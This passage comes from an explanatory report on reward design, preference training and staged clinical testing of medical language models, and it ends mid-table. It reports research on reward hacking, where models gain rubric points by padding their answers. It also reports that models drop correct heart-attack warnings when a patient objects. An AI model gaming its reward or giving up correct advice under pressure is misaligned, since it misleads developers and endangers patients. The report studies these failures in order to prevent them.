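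*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that its method improved calibration on difficult question-answering tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning worsened it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. The medical rewards described above, for pathology, heart disease, exam questions and rare diseases, score correct answers, evidence or well-ordered lists, but none scores a stated probability.

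A medical version would also have to ask for the probability that the decision depends on. If a model gives the man with chest pain an 80% chance of reflux, the other 20% could be a heart attack or a strained muscle. The department's 2% threshold applies to the chance of a heart attack, so the developer should have the model estimate that chance, even when its first diagnosis is something else, and score the estimate against what happened.

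### Rewards from written criteria

Rubric rewards can score things that checking against a known diagnosis can't, such as whether an answer explained the danger clearly or asked about allergies before recommending a drug. Someone has to write suitable criteria for them. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025).

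*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has a grader model score each answer against a rubric, as HealthBench does, and uses the score as the reward for GRPO. Some criteria carry negative points, which lower the score when an answer does something harmful but don't count towards the maximum. In the earlier rubric for the man with chest pain, a polished reflux answer earned 9 points out of 14. If the rubric also took away 8 points for telling him that his heart is fine, a reflux answer that told him this would earn 1 out of 14, or 7%. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate that error.

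OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but researchers now also train on it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on the easier conversations and tests on the hardest. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains only on criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to send someone to emergency care, and describes them as unambiguous. That may be optimistic, since physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

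*Health-SCORE* (2026) compares several kinds of rubric. Its method selects the relevant items for each conversation from a set of reusable criteria, so developers don't have to write a new list every time. Models trained this way did better than models trained on automatically written rubrics, and about as well as those trained on HealthBench's own criteria. They also improved on the hardest HealthBench conversations and on a medical test from a different source. This is encouraging for developers who can't hire hundreds of physicians to write criteria. However, the main tests score answers against written criteria, as the training did, so they can't reveal errors that such criteria overlook.

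The grader is another weak point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a weak grader. The patterns it found with its own rubrics also appeared on HealthBench, though less strongly. The paper links this difference to HealthBench's better balance between criteria for what an answer should include and criteria for what it should leave out. Even there, 76% of the criteria are for things to include and only 22.5% are for things to leave out, so a model can often gain points by adding more to its answer.

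### Errors that rubrics miss

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scoring detects medical mistakes. They had another model insert a single error into each of a set of answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. They then scored both versions of each answer with the same rubric and grader.

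The most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version. In the overall score, a win for the original answer counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An average of 0.5 means that the rubric does not distinguish between the two versions. HealthBench scored 0.599, so the original won about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. The original won most of the comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error.

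Wrong doses and numerical cut-offs were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed these errors agreed strongly that they could change a patient's care. The rubrics were better at detecting errors their writers could foresee, such as failing to send a patient for urgent treatment. If GRPO compares two answers that differ only in a dose and the rubric scores them equally, training does not discourage the dangerous one. Farrow and colleagues also cite work by Mahmoud and others in which training on rubrics made answers more complete but less factual.

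The inserted errors weren't all serious. Twelve reviewers, four of them medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned errors such as overconfidence and invented evidence, which may mislead a reader without changing the recommended treatment. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers left out the four most disputed types of error.

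A better grader isn't enough to solve the problem. When the researchers repeated part of the test with two other grader models, a tie was still the most common result for each. The graders varied, especially on general criteria such as overall accuracy, while specific criteria gave them a fact to check. In a separate experiment with rubrics written from reference information, removing the criteria that checked facts raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 3.6% to 39%.

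Farrow and colleagues also tried looking up each claim in outside sources. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method flagged the inserted error in about 78%, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those claims may have been wrong. Still, using the method as a reward without that verification could teach a model to leave out true statements that are hard to find online.

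### How far a rubric is still a preference

With a rubric, graders check whether an answer meets criteria that physicians chose, instead of picking the answer they prefer. The rubric still depends on physicians' judgment, because the points for each criterion reflect how much they care about it. Patient outcomes can't show that an answer should get 5 points for naming a heart attack and 2 for using plain language.

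Writing the criteria in advance removes one weakness of preference data. If a physician decides before seeing any answers that they must mention a heart attack, a well-written answer about reflux can't sway the score. A hospital can also inspect the criteria and object to an item or its weight, as critics did with the race adjustment in the equation for estimating kidney function. But the criteria can miss errors that a pharmacist comparing two answers might notice, such as a hundredfold overdose.

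If physicians wrote a criterion about the diagnosis after reading only the man's messages, it is their educated guess, and training on it teaches the model to agree with them. A criterion based on his blood tests and follow-up records a verified outcome instead. *MetaRubric* similarly inserts the known label for each of its labelled examples into a standard list of criteria.

The developer can also stop the other items from making up for a missed danger. They can give a score of 0 to any answer that doesn't name a heart attack as a leading possibility, instead of giving 5 points to answers that do. The polished reflux answer's score then falls from 64% to 0, and clarity and tone affect the score only among answers that recognise the danger.

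## Where preference training belongs, and how to limit it

Two replies can both tell the man with chest pain that he may be having a heart attack, yet only one may get him to go to hospital. One lists the possible causes of chest pain and doesn't tell him what to do until the fourth paragraph. The other tells him to call an ambulance now and then explains why. His blood test can't show which reply is clearer, and patients like him are the best judges of that.

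The clarity of a warning can matter as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis. The model in the emergency department example raises an alarm for 285 of the 300 heart attacks and misses 15. Suppose it sent its warnings to patients at home, and one in ten stayed there because the message confused them. About 28 people with heart attacks would then get no help, nearly twice as many as the model missed.

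Preference data suits this problem because patients can say which of two explanations they understood, even if they couldn't write a better one. Patients can also judge tone, for instance when a model has to tell someone that a scan looks like cancer. Doctors can say which of two summaries helped them find what they needed, provided they also have the full record. Otherwise they may prefer a summary that is shorter because it leaves out an allergy.

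Preference training needs more care when doctor and patient share the decision. Whether someone with a painful knee should have surgery or physiotherapy depends partly on how he feels about risk, recovery time and pain, so his preference should count. But RLHF learns from other people's preferences, and with a weak penalty it can turn a slight majority among raters into the same advice for nearly every patient. It would be better for raters to judge how well the model describes the options and asks what matters to the patient. His answer can then guide the recommendation.

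### Four clinical tasks with and without DPO

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DPO improves on supervised fine-tuning in two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model received supervised training, then DPO on the same cases.

The table gives the results for Llama3 first and Mistral second. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

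| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: urinary infection or not (F1) | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning: exam questions (accuracy) | 7% / 22% | 28% / 33% | 36% / 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (rating out of 5) | 4.11 / 3.93 | 4.21 / 3.98 | 4.34 / 4.08 |
| Triage: doctor or assistant should reply (F1) | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
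| Triage: urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

(The paper's results section gives 0.58 rather than 0.52 for Mistral.) DPO made no significant difference to classification. For both models, it significantly improved clinical reasoning, summaries and the choice of who should reply, but it significantly improved the judgement of urgency only for Llama3. An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a fifth task, explaining a patient's low blood sodium from three laboratory values. Neither kind of training produced a significant improvement on that task.

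The gains on these tasks are evidence for DPO as an algorithm when someone has already decided which answer is right. They don't show that clinicians' preferences improve diagnosis, because no clinician compared two answers to make the training pairs. For the exam questions, the preferred answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. For classification, the preferred answer was a physician's label and the rejected answer was the opposite label. One physician labelled all the triage messages, following written criteria.

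In the triage tasks, the rejected answers added no information, since a message that needs a doctor isn't one for an assistant. The improvement must have come from how DPO uses the labels. Savage and colleagues suggest that learning from wrong answers as well as right ones helps a model recognise more complex patterns, but they didn't test this.

Of these tasks, summarization comes closest to a matter of taste, but GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. An older, weaker model wrote the rejected summaries. The higher ratings therefore show that the models moved towards the kind of summary GPT-4 rates highly, which a ward doctor might not prefer.

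DPO took two to four times as much computing as supervised training. On one graphics processor, 1,000 steps of training on summaries took 160 minutes with DPO and 50 minutes with supervised training. The difference is a small expense for a hospital.

F1 also doesn't show what share of urgent messages a triage model misses, which a hospital needs to know. A model with 85% sensitivity and a 98% positive predictive value has an F1 of 0.91 and misses 15% of urgent messages. A model with the two figures reversed has the same F1 but misses 2%.

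### Preferences about how to reach a diagnosis

Physicians can also prefer different orders for a consultation. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, noticed that some doctors collect all the information before diagnosing, while others suggest a diagnosis early and then check it. They suspected that mixing the two styles in preference data made models either diagnose too soon or ask questions endlessly.

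The researchers drew a flowchart of a consultation and turned it into six rules, such as checking the patient's condition before diagnosing and explaining the proposed treatment. They trained a model on 1,800 hand-checked examples to score how well a conversation followed each rule. They took 4,000 real online consultations, had ChatGPT write an alternative reply and continuation for each, and used the scores to choose the preferred reply in each pair for DPO training.

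In a test, the trained models questioned simulated patients in 72 cases from a Chinese medical textbook, for up to five rounds of conversation. Two doctors marked each consultation against a checklist. DPO raised the rate of correct diagnoses from 39.1% to 56.7% for one small model and from 33.8% to 54.4% for another.

In a follow-up, *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (2024), the same team compared three ways of ranking the replies. These are the results for the first model:

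| Basis for ranking the replies | Key symptoms found | Key tests recommended | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's overall preference | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| The flowchart's rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| A plan GPT-4 wrote for each case | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

When GPT-4 simply picked the better reply, training on its choices made the model worse at asking about symptoms. Its judgments were much more useful when it had a plan to compare the replies with. Part of that advantage may have come from better replies, though, because GPT-4 wrote a new one when neither reply stood out as following the plan, which happened in about 60% of pairs. The study also used GPT-4's preferences in place of doctors', so it doesn't show how well doctors' overall preferences would have worked.

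How the researchers combined the rules mattered almost as much as the rules themselves. When they added up the six scores, the model got 42.6% of diagnoses right, because asking about symptoms counted for only one of the six. In the version that reached 56.7%, a step earned little credit if the model had skipped the one before it.

### Give raters better information and narrower questions

**Raters should see the verified diagnosis.** A rater who knows that the man was having a heart attack is unlikely to choose the reflux answer for its pleasant tone. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related method for chatbots that advise consumers, in which people or another model rate the advice after seeing a simulated outcome. It argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising the user's expectations. A hospital can show raters what happened, so it doesn't have to rely on the accuracy of a simulator.

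This method works only for past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. It can also create hindsight bias. If a reply gave a well-founded 10% chance that a patient was having a heart attack, and he was, a rater may mark the estimate as a mistake. Raters should therefore also see the information the model had at the time, and the developer should score the probabilities separately against outcomes.

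**Preference training can target one quality at a time.** *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) identifies six qualities of a good doctor's question, including clarity, relevance to the diagnosis and not leading the patient. A large language model rewrote real questions from an online health forum to make them better or worse on one quality. The researchers trained a separate small model on each quality, then averaged the models' parameters.

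The combined model questioned a simulated patient, and another program chose a diagnosis or other answer from a list. The program answered 87.75% of 302 test questions correctly, compared with 83.77% when the model was trained on pairs labeled only "better" or "worse" overall. This 12-question difference could be due to chance. Medical experts liked the two models' questions equally well, so their preferences did not reveal any difference in accuracy.

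Another version made the same point more sharply. Experts preferred its questions 86.3% of the time, but it reached only 84.44%.

Rating each quality separately takes more time, and someone has to choose the qualities well. When Li and colleagues left out "not leading the patient", accuracy fell to 81.79%.

**Requiring reasons.** In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked the rater which option was better and whether either was unsafe, so that training could distinguish dangerous options from merely inferior ones. The training target for the preferred option was 1 if the other was dangerous and 0.75 if it was only worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores meet a target of 0.75 when they differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, while training toward a target of 1 keeps pushing them apart.

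They tested this on a simulated island, where a program learned to reach a goal without falling into the water. Adding the warning cut the share of training runs with at least one fatal fall from 6.1% to 3.4%, but the program needed about 19% more questions. The rater was a simulated teacher that always answered correctly. But a doctor who doesn't know that an answer is dangerous can't flag it, and busy doctors may skip the question, as they usually did on the MedArena website.

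**Using raters from the relevant specialty is a sensible precaution.** A cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice that a reply about chest pain has left out a warning sign. But specialists still need the full record, and their time is expensive. A developer can run the audit of past cases with both specialists and general doctors, and pay for specialists only where they choose the correct answer more often.

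### Limit what the ratings can change

Better questions reduce errors in preference data, but training on that data can still affect parts of an answer that nobody meant to change. In the infertility study, DPO sharply reduced the accuracy of the initial diagnosis while other decisions barely changed.

**Raters should compare only answers that are equally correct.** If both replies tell the man that he may be having a heart attack, his vote can't favour the wrong diagnosis. Developers need verified outcomes to select such pairs, and have to discard the rest. Preferences between the remaining answers may also be harder to predict. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) tested a reward model with 150 pairs and found that it predicted people's preferences significantly less well when several answers could be correct. Developers may need several raters for each pair and should record how their votes split.

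This filter isn't enough by itself. If raters compare only correct replies and consistently choose the more reassuring one, the reward model learns to score reassurance highly. During reinforcement learning, it may then give an even higher score to a reply that says the pain is only reflux.

**Accuracy should have a separate reward**, because a preference score is a poor guide to correctness, even in arithmetic. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reports that a reward model scored a non-trivial share of correct answers to school maths problems below wrong answers to the same problem. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) adds correctness checks to the preference score, giving each part a weight of 1.

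A simple sum can still let style make up for a wrong diagnosis, as the rubric for the man with chest pain did. Giving accuracy more weight helps only if that weight exceeds the largest advantage style can give, and preference scores have no fixed maximum. It is safer to give no credit for style unless the reply gets the diagnosis right. Either way, the developer needs a verified outcome for every case used in this stage, which leaves much less training data.

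The strongest restriction on preference training is to train one model to diagnose, freeze it, and train a second model to explain its conclusions. The evidence comes from school maths. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a single model both to solve problems and to write solutions that are easy to check. That model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct.

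Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated the two jobs by training a solver, freezing it, and then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. The translator was rewarded for convincing a smaller checking model only when the solver's answer was right. It was also trained to argue for wrong answers, to teach the checker to spot them.

| Model | Correct answers |
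|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Frozen solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the downside of training one model for both jobs, because that model had no room to reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Still, the experiment shows that a second model can reword an answer while barely affecting its accuracy.

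A hospital's frozen model might produce "heart attack 10%, go to hospital now", and the second model would turn this into a message for the patient. Patients' ratings would train only the second model. A program should check that the message includes the diagnosis, the probability and the instruction, since a message can mention a heart attack and still leave the patient thinking he can wait until Monday.

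This arrangement requires running two models, and the explanation may not reflect how the first model reached its result. It also can't correct the first model's mistakes. If patients like reassurance, the 15 people wrongly cleared will receive a more convincing message than before, so every all-clear message should also say when to come back. The arrangement also doesn't suit a model that interviews patients, because changing how it asks questions changes the information it collects.

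### An acceptance check

Whatever limits a developer uses, the hospital should compare the model before and after preference training. Suppose both versions are tested on the same 10,000 emergency visits, 300 of them heart attacks, and have the same specificity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' rating of clarity, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 90% |
| Missed heart attacks | 18 | 30 |
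| Equal-weight average of clarity and sensitivity | 83% | 89% |

The new model misses 12 more heart attacks, but its average score is higher. To get the average, the developer divides clarity by 5, which turns 3.6 into 72% and 4.4 into 88%. With a weight $w$ on sensitivity, the change in the score is

$$-0.04\,w + 0.16\,(1-w)$$

This is positive whenever $w$ is below 0.8, so a developer could give sensitivity three-quarters of the weight, believe that safety came first, and still approve the new model. With equal weights, the gain in clarity could offset 48 extra missed heart attacks, and the average wouldn't fall until sensitivity dropped below 78%.

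The break-even weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the developer treats the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, as zero, the new model passes unless sensitivity gets more than 83% of the weight.

With a fixed floor, the hospital decides before training to reject any model with a sensitivity below, say, 94%. The new model's sensitivity is 90%, so the hospital rejects it, whatever patients think of its wording. Among models that pass, the hospital can choose the one that patients find clearest. It also needs a floor for specificity, because a model that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100%.

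Even with a floor, the measurements are uncertain, so the hospital should compare which heart attacks each version missed. If the new model misses 15 that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed, the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it misses 40 and catches 28, the net loss is also 12, but chance could easily explain it. The hospital would then need more cases to tell whether the new model is worse.

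A clearer model could save more people even if it misses more heart attacks. If 90% of patients follow the old model's warnings and 96% follow the new model's, the number of people with heart attacks who go to hospital rises from 254 to 259 out of 300. But a clarity rating doesn't show that more patients would follow the advice, so the hospital would have to measure that directly. The developer could also keep the old model's diagnoses, which have 94% sensitivity, and train only the wording. If 96% of patients then followed the warnings, 271 of the 300 would go to hospital.

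## Test the system on verified cases and then on patients

A model that keeps its sensitivity above 94% on old records can still fail when a frightened patient says little about his pain or misreads its advice. A hospital can find such problems only by testing with people, which costs more and can hurt someone. It should therefore start with the tests that put nobody at risk, and the model should pass each test before going on to the next. The hospital should write down beforehand which results would stop the work, because people who have spent a year on a project can easily explain away bad results.

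| Test | What it can show | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases with verified outcomes | How many diseases the model finds in records it hasn't seen, and with how many false alarms | Sensitivity or specificity below the hospital's floor |
| Another hospital and a later period | Whether its accuracy depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits | A fall below the same floors |
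| Pushback and real users | Whether good advice survives doubts, omissions and misunderstandings | Warnings disappear when users object, or users decide no better with the model than without it |
| Silent running beside normal care | Accuracy and number of alarms among all current patients | The model clears emergencies that staff catch, or raises more alarms than they can check |
| Supervised pilot | Whether patients and staff can use it, and which problems are common | A supervisor has to prevent serious harm, and nobody has yet found and fixed the cause |
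| Randomised trial | Whether patients fare better | Patients fare worse, or the benefit is too small to justify the cost |

### Held-out cases

Held-out cases are cases the developer has not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. They should come from consecutive patients, because testing only interesting cases doesn't measure how well the model handles ordinary ones. If a patient has visited several times, either all of the visits should be held out or none, because otherwise the model may recognise the patient.

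The hospital also has to allow for chance. If the model catches 282 of 300 heart attacks, its measured sensitivity is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 96%. For the hospital to be confident that the true sensitivity is at least 94%, the model would need to catch about 291.

The most publicised recent test on past cases is of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses or vetoing expensive tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was given two or three sentences about each patient. It could then ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before committing to one diagnosis. A second model held the case file and revealed only what the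 system asked for. If the file didn't contain a requested result, this model invented one that fitted the rest of the case. A third model graded the diagnosis.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. PSM reports that physicians without those materials reached only 22%, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the doctors' working conditions. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the physicians also worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. It also reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel reached 78.9%, so most of the accuracy came from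 the underlying model.

This is strong evidence that current models can work through a difficult written case. But unusual published cases can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in a man with reflux.

Microsoft also tested the system on 325 emergency cases, where it scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. The hospital had admitted all of these patients, so the test leaves out people whom doctors sent home, including any whose heart attacks they missed. The answer key may also contain errors. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 records in the wider collection and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18%. Some corrections may have been small, but if 18% of the diagnoses in an answer key were plainly wrong, a system that was always right would score only 82%.

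### Another hospital and a later period

Testing the model at a new hospital can expose faults that the training data and held-out cases from the original hospital share, as the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model did. Testing it on later cases from the original hospital shows whether it still works after the introduction of a new troponin test, new staff or a change in the department's mix of patients.

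Another reason to test language models on recent cases is that their training data may include the older ones. A model can "diagnose" a case from 2018 by repeating the answer from the published article. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases partly to check for this, since many were published after the models' training data ended. A hospital's unpublished records are even less likely to have been in the training data.

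A model that performs poorly at the new hospital may still be fixable. If it ranks patients correctly but its probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, the developer can correct the probabilities and test again on different patients. If it no longer distinguishes heart attacks from reflux, changing the threshold won't help, and the work should stop until someone knows why.

### Add the user

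So far the model has received tidy records, but Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

Developers can approximate real use with little extra work by presenting each held-out case several times. The model first gets a neutral message, then the same message with "I think it's just reflux" added, and then an objection to its answer. The developer counts how many correct warnings the model withdraws. Suppose it recognises 285 of the 300 heart attacks from neutral messages but drops 5% of those warnings when the patient objects. The number of missed heart attacks then rises from 15 to about 29. The models tested by Kim and colleagues abandoned correct answers often enough to make this a realistic worry.

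AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a larger test of this type, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases under 16 different conditions each. They compared its advice with three physicians' judgements of urgency and found significant limitations in how it handled acute problems. Varying the cases is a good way to find out what changes a model's advice. But the 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so a developer shouldn't calculate confidence intervals as if there had been 960 patients.

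Real users cause failures that scripted users don't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

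| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a model did significantly better at naming a condition and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, and often missed it because the user had left something out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the relevant information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Many users who saw the right condition failed to include it in their answer. It was hard to pick out, since only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct. Two users described the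 symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, yet the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models licensing-exam questions on the same topics, the scores were usually higher than the users' results and largely uncorrelated with them. Exam questions supply the facts, so they can't test whether a model would have obtained them from a patient. When simulated users took the place of the people, they did better, and their results were only weakly related to the real users' results. Most of the interactive medical projects train or test on simulated patients, so their results may not carry over to real ones.

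The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old. One of the researchers says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The models' age is still a reason to repeat the experiment, since a newer model might ask better questions and the percentages could change a lot.

A Chinese trial, which Okaz reports from *Nature Health*, had a more encouraging result with LungDiag, a respiratory disease chatbot that also uses GPT-4o. The trial randomly assigned 2,400 adults without medical training to use either LungDiag or ordinary internet search. The main analysis covers 2,176 of them.

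| | LungDiag | Internet search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on diagnosis | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Correct on urgency | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| Sensitivity for high-priority cases | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Specificity for high-priority cases | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| Median time | 527 seconds | 461 seconds |

Several differences could explain why these users gained and the British ones didn't. LungDiag covers one group of diseases. Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Prevention, Diagnosis, and Triage*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes LungDiag as GPT-4o fine-tuned with a specialised database. The Chinese researchers also switched off AI features in the other group's search engines. The trial still shows that people can benefit from a chatbot on at least some written cases.

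The improvement was four times as large for diagnosis as for urgency. LungDiag users would recognise about 257 of 300 urgent cases and miss about 43, while internet search users would recognise about 243. Urgency has also been harder in other tests. *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage* reports that the best of eight systems came close to physicians' earlier diagnostic scores on 48 short cases, but did less well on triage. Part of the difficulty may come from the answer key, because the right level of care depends on how much risk one accepts, so the "correct" answer is usually a panel's opinion. Bean and colleagues had three doctors revise each scenario until they all agreed, but most real patients are less clear-cut.

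For a hospital, judging urgency correctly matters more than naming the disease correctly. A man who thinks he has angina and goes to hospital is safer than one who correctly suspects a heart attack and waits until morning.

### Silent running

In silent running, the model receives live data and records answers that neither staff nor patients see. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's newer sepsis model this way. Because nobody acts on the answers, they can't influence the tests and treatments later used to check them. The hospital can also find practical faults, such as a blood result that reaches the software an hour after the doctor has read it.

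Suppose the emergency department runs its model silently for 10,000 visits and gets the 4,165 alarms from the earlier example. Staff would have had to check more than four in ten patients. Even if the model's sensitivity is excellent, the department may not be able to manage that many checks. The department should also follow up a random sample of the patients whom neither the doctors nor the model suspected.

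Microsoft plans a study in Boston that comes close to this design. According to UA.News, consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study won't be completely silent, since a question from the software may prompt a patient to mention something to the doctor. The results will matter more to a hospital than the 83%. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects major deployments in 2027.

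### A supervised pilot with 98 patients

AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses, has moved on to tests with real patients, and *The Lancet* published the first study in October 2026. An earlier version of that study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the method in detail.

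One hundred patients with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them then saw their clinician. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. A physician watched each conversation through screen sharing and was instructed to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to review all the data, which would be a good step for other pilots too.

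The supervisors didn't stop any conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that they found one hallucination and provided clinical clarification in five cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe one case in which the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. This didn't count as a stop, but the patient might have been less safe without it. Libnanews' *AMIE* also reports that a clinician judged the chatbot somewhat harmful because its list included lymphoma, a cancer, and this might have made the patient anxious.

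Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), among the first three for 73 (75%), and first for 55 (56%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 90% runs from about 82% to 94%.

These figures are less reliable because a diagnostic test had confirmed only 46 of the final diagnoses. The other 52 were based on a clinician's judgement, and the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visits. Some of the agreement may therefore come from clinicians who followed AMIE's suggestion. AMIE did tend to be more accurate for these 52 patients, but they may also have had simpler illnesses.

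Other physicians rated the lists and treatment plans without knowing whether AMIE or a clinician had produced them. Their ratings didn't differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Such ratings can identify a plan that no clinic could carry out. But they can't replace measuring patients' outcomes, because physicians can find a wrong diagnosis reasonable, as the audits of clinicians' preferences showed. A study of 98 patients could also easily miss a real difference in safety.

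The pilot tested a whole system, so it can't show whether any particular training method worked. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, along with instructions and software for each phase of the conversation. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests of MAI-DxO, LungDiag and the chatbots in the British study have the same limitation, because those are also whole systems that combine several kinds of training.

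### What no safety stops can prove

If the true rate of safety stops is $p$, and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

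| Conversations without a stop | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 98 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

AMIE's 98 conversations are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or 300 stops in every 10,000 conversations. The rate may well be far lower, but the pilot was too small to show that. To support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 conversations with no stops, about 4,750 with one, or about 6,300 with two.

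The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the ones in the pilot, that the software stays the same and that supervisors notice every danger. If a hospital opened AMIE to people no nurse had screened, it could learn very little about the risk from the 98 conversations.

How well a test can measure the miss rate for a dangerous disease depends on how many of the patients had the disease. Three thousand conversations about chest pain would include about 90 heart attacks. If the model missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the model would have to catch about 300 heart attacks without a miss, which would take all 10,000 visits in the example.

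### Subgroups and rare, dangerous diseases

A good overall result can hide a group for whom the model works badly. In the example, the model catches 285 of 300 heart attacks. Suppose the results for men and women are as follows:

| | Heart attacks | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
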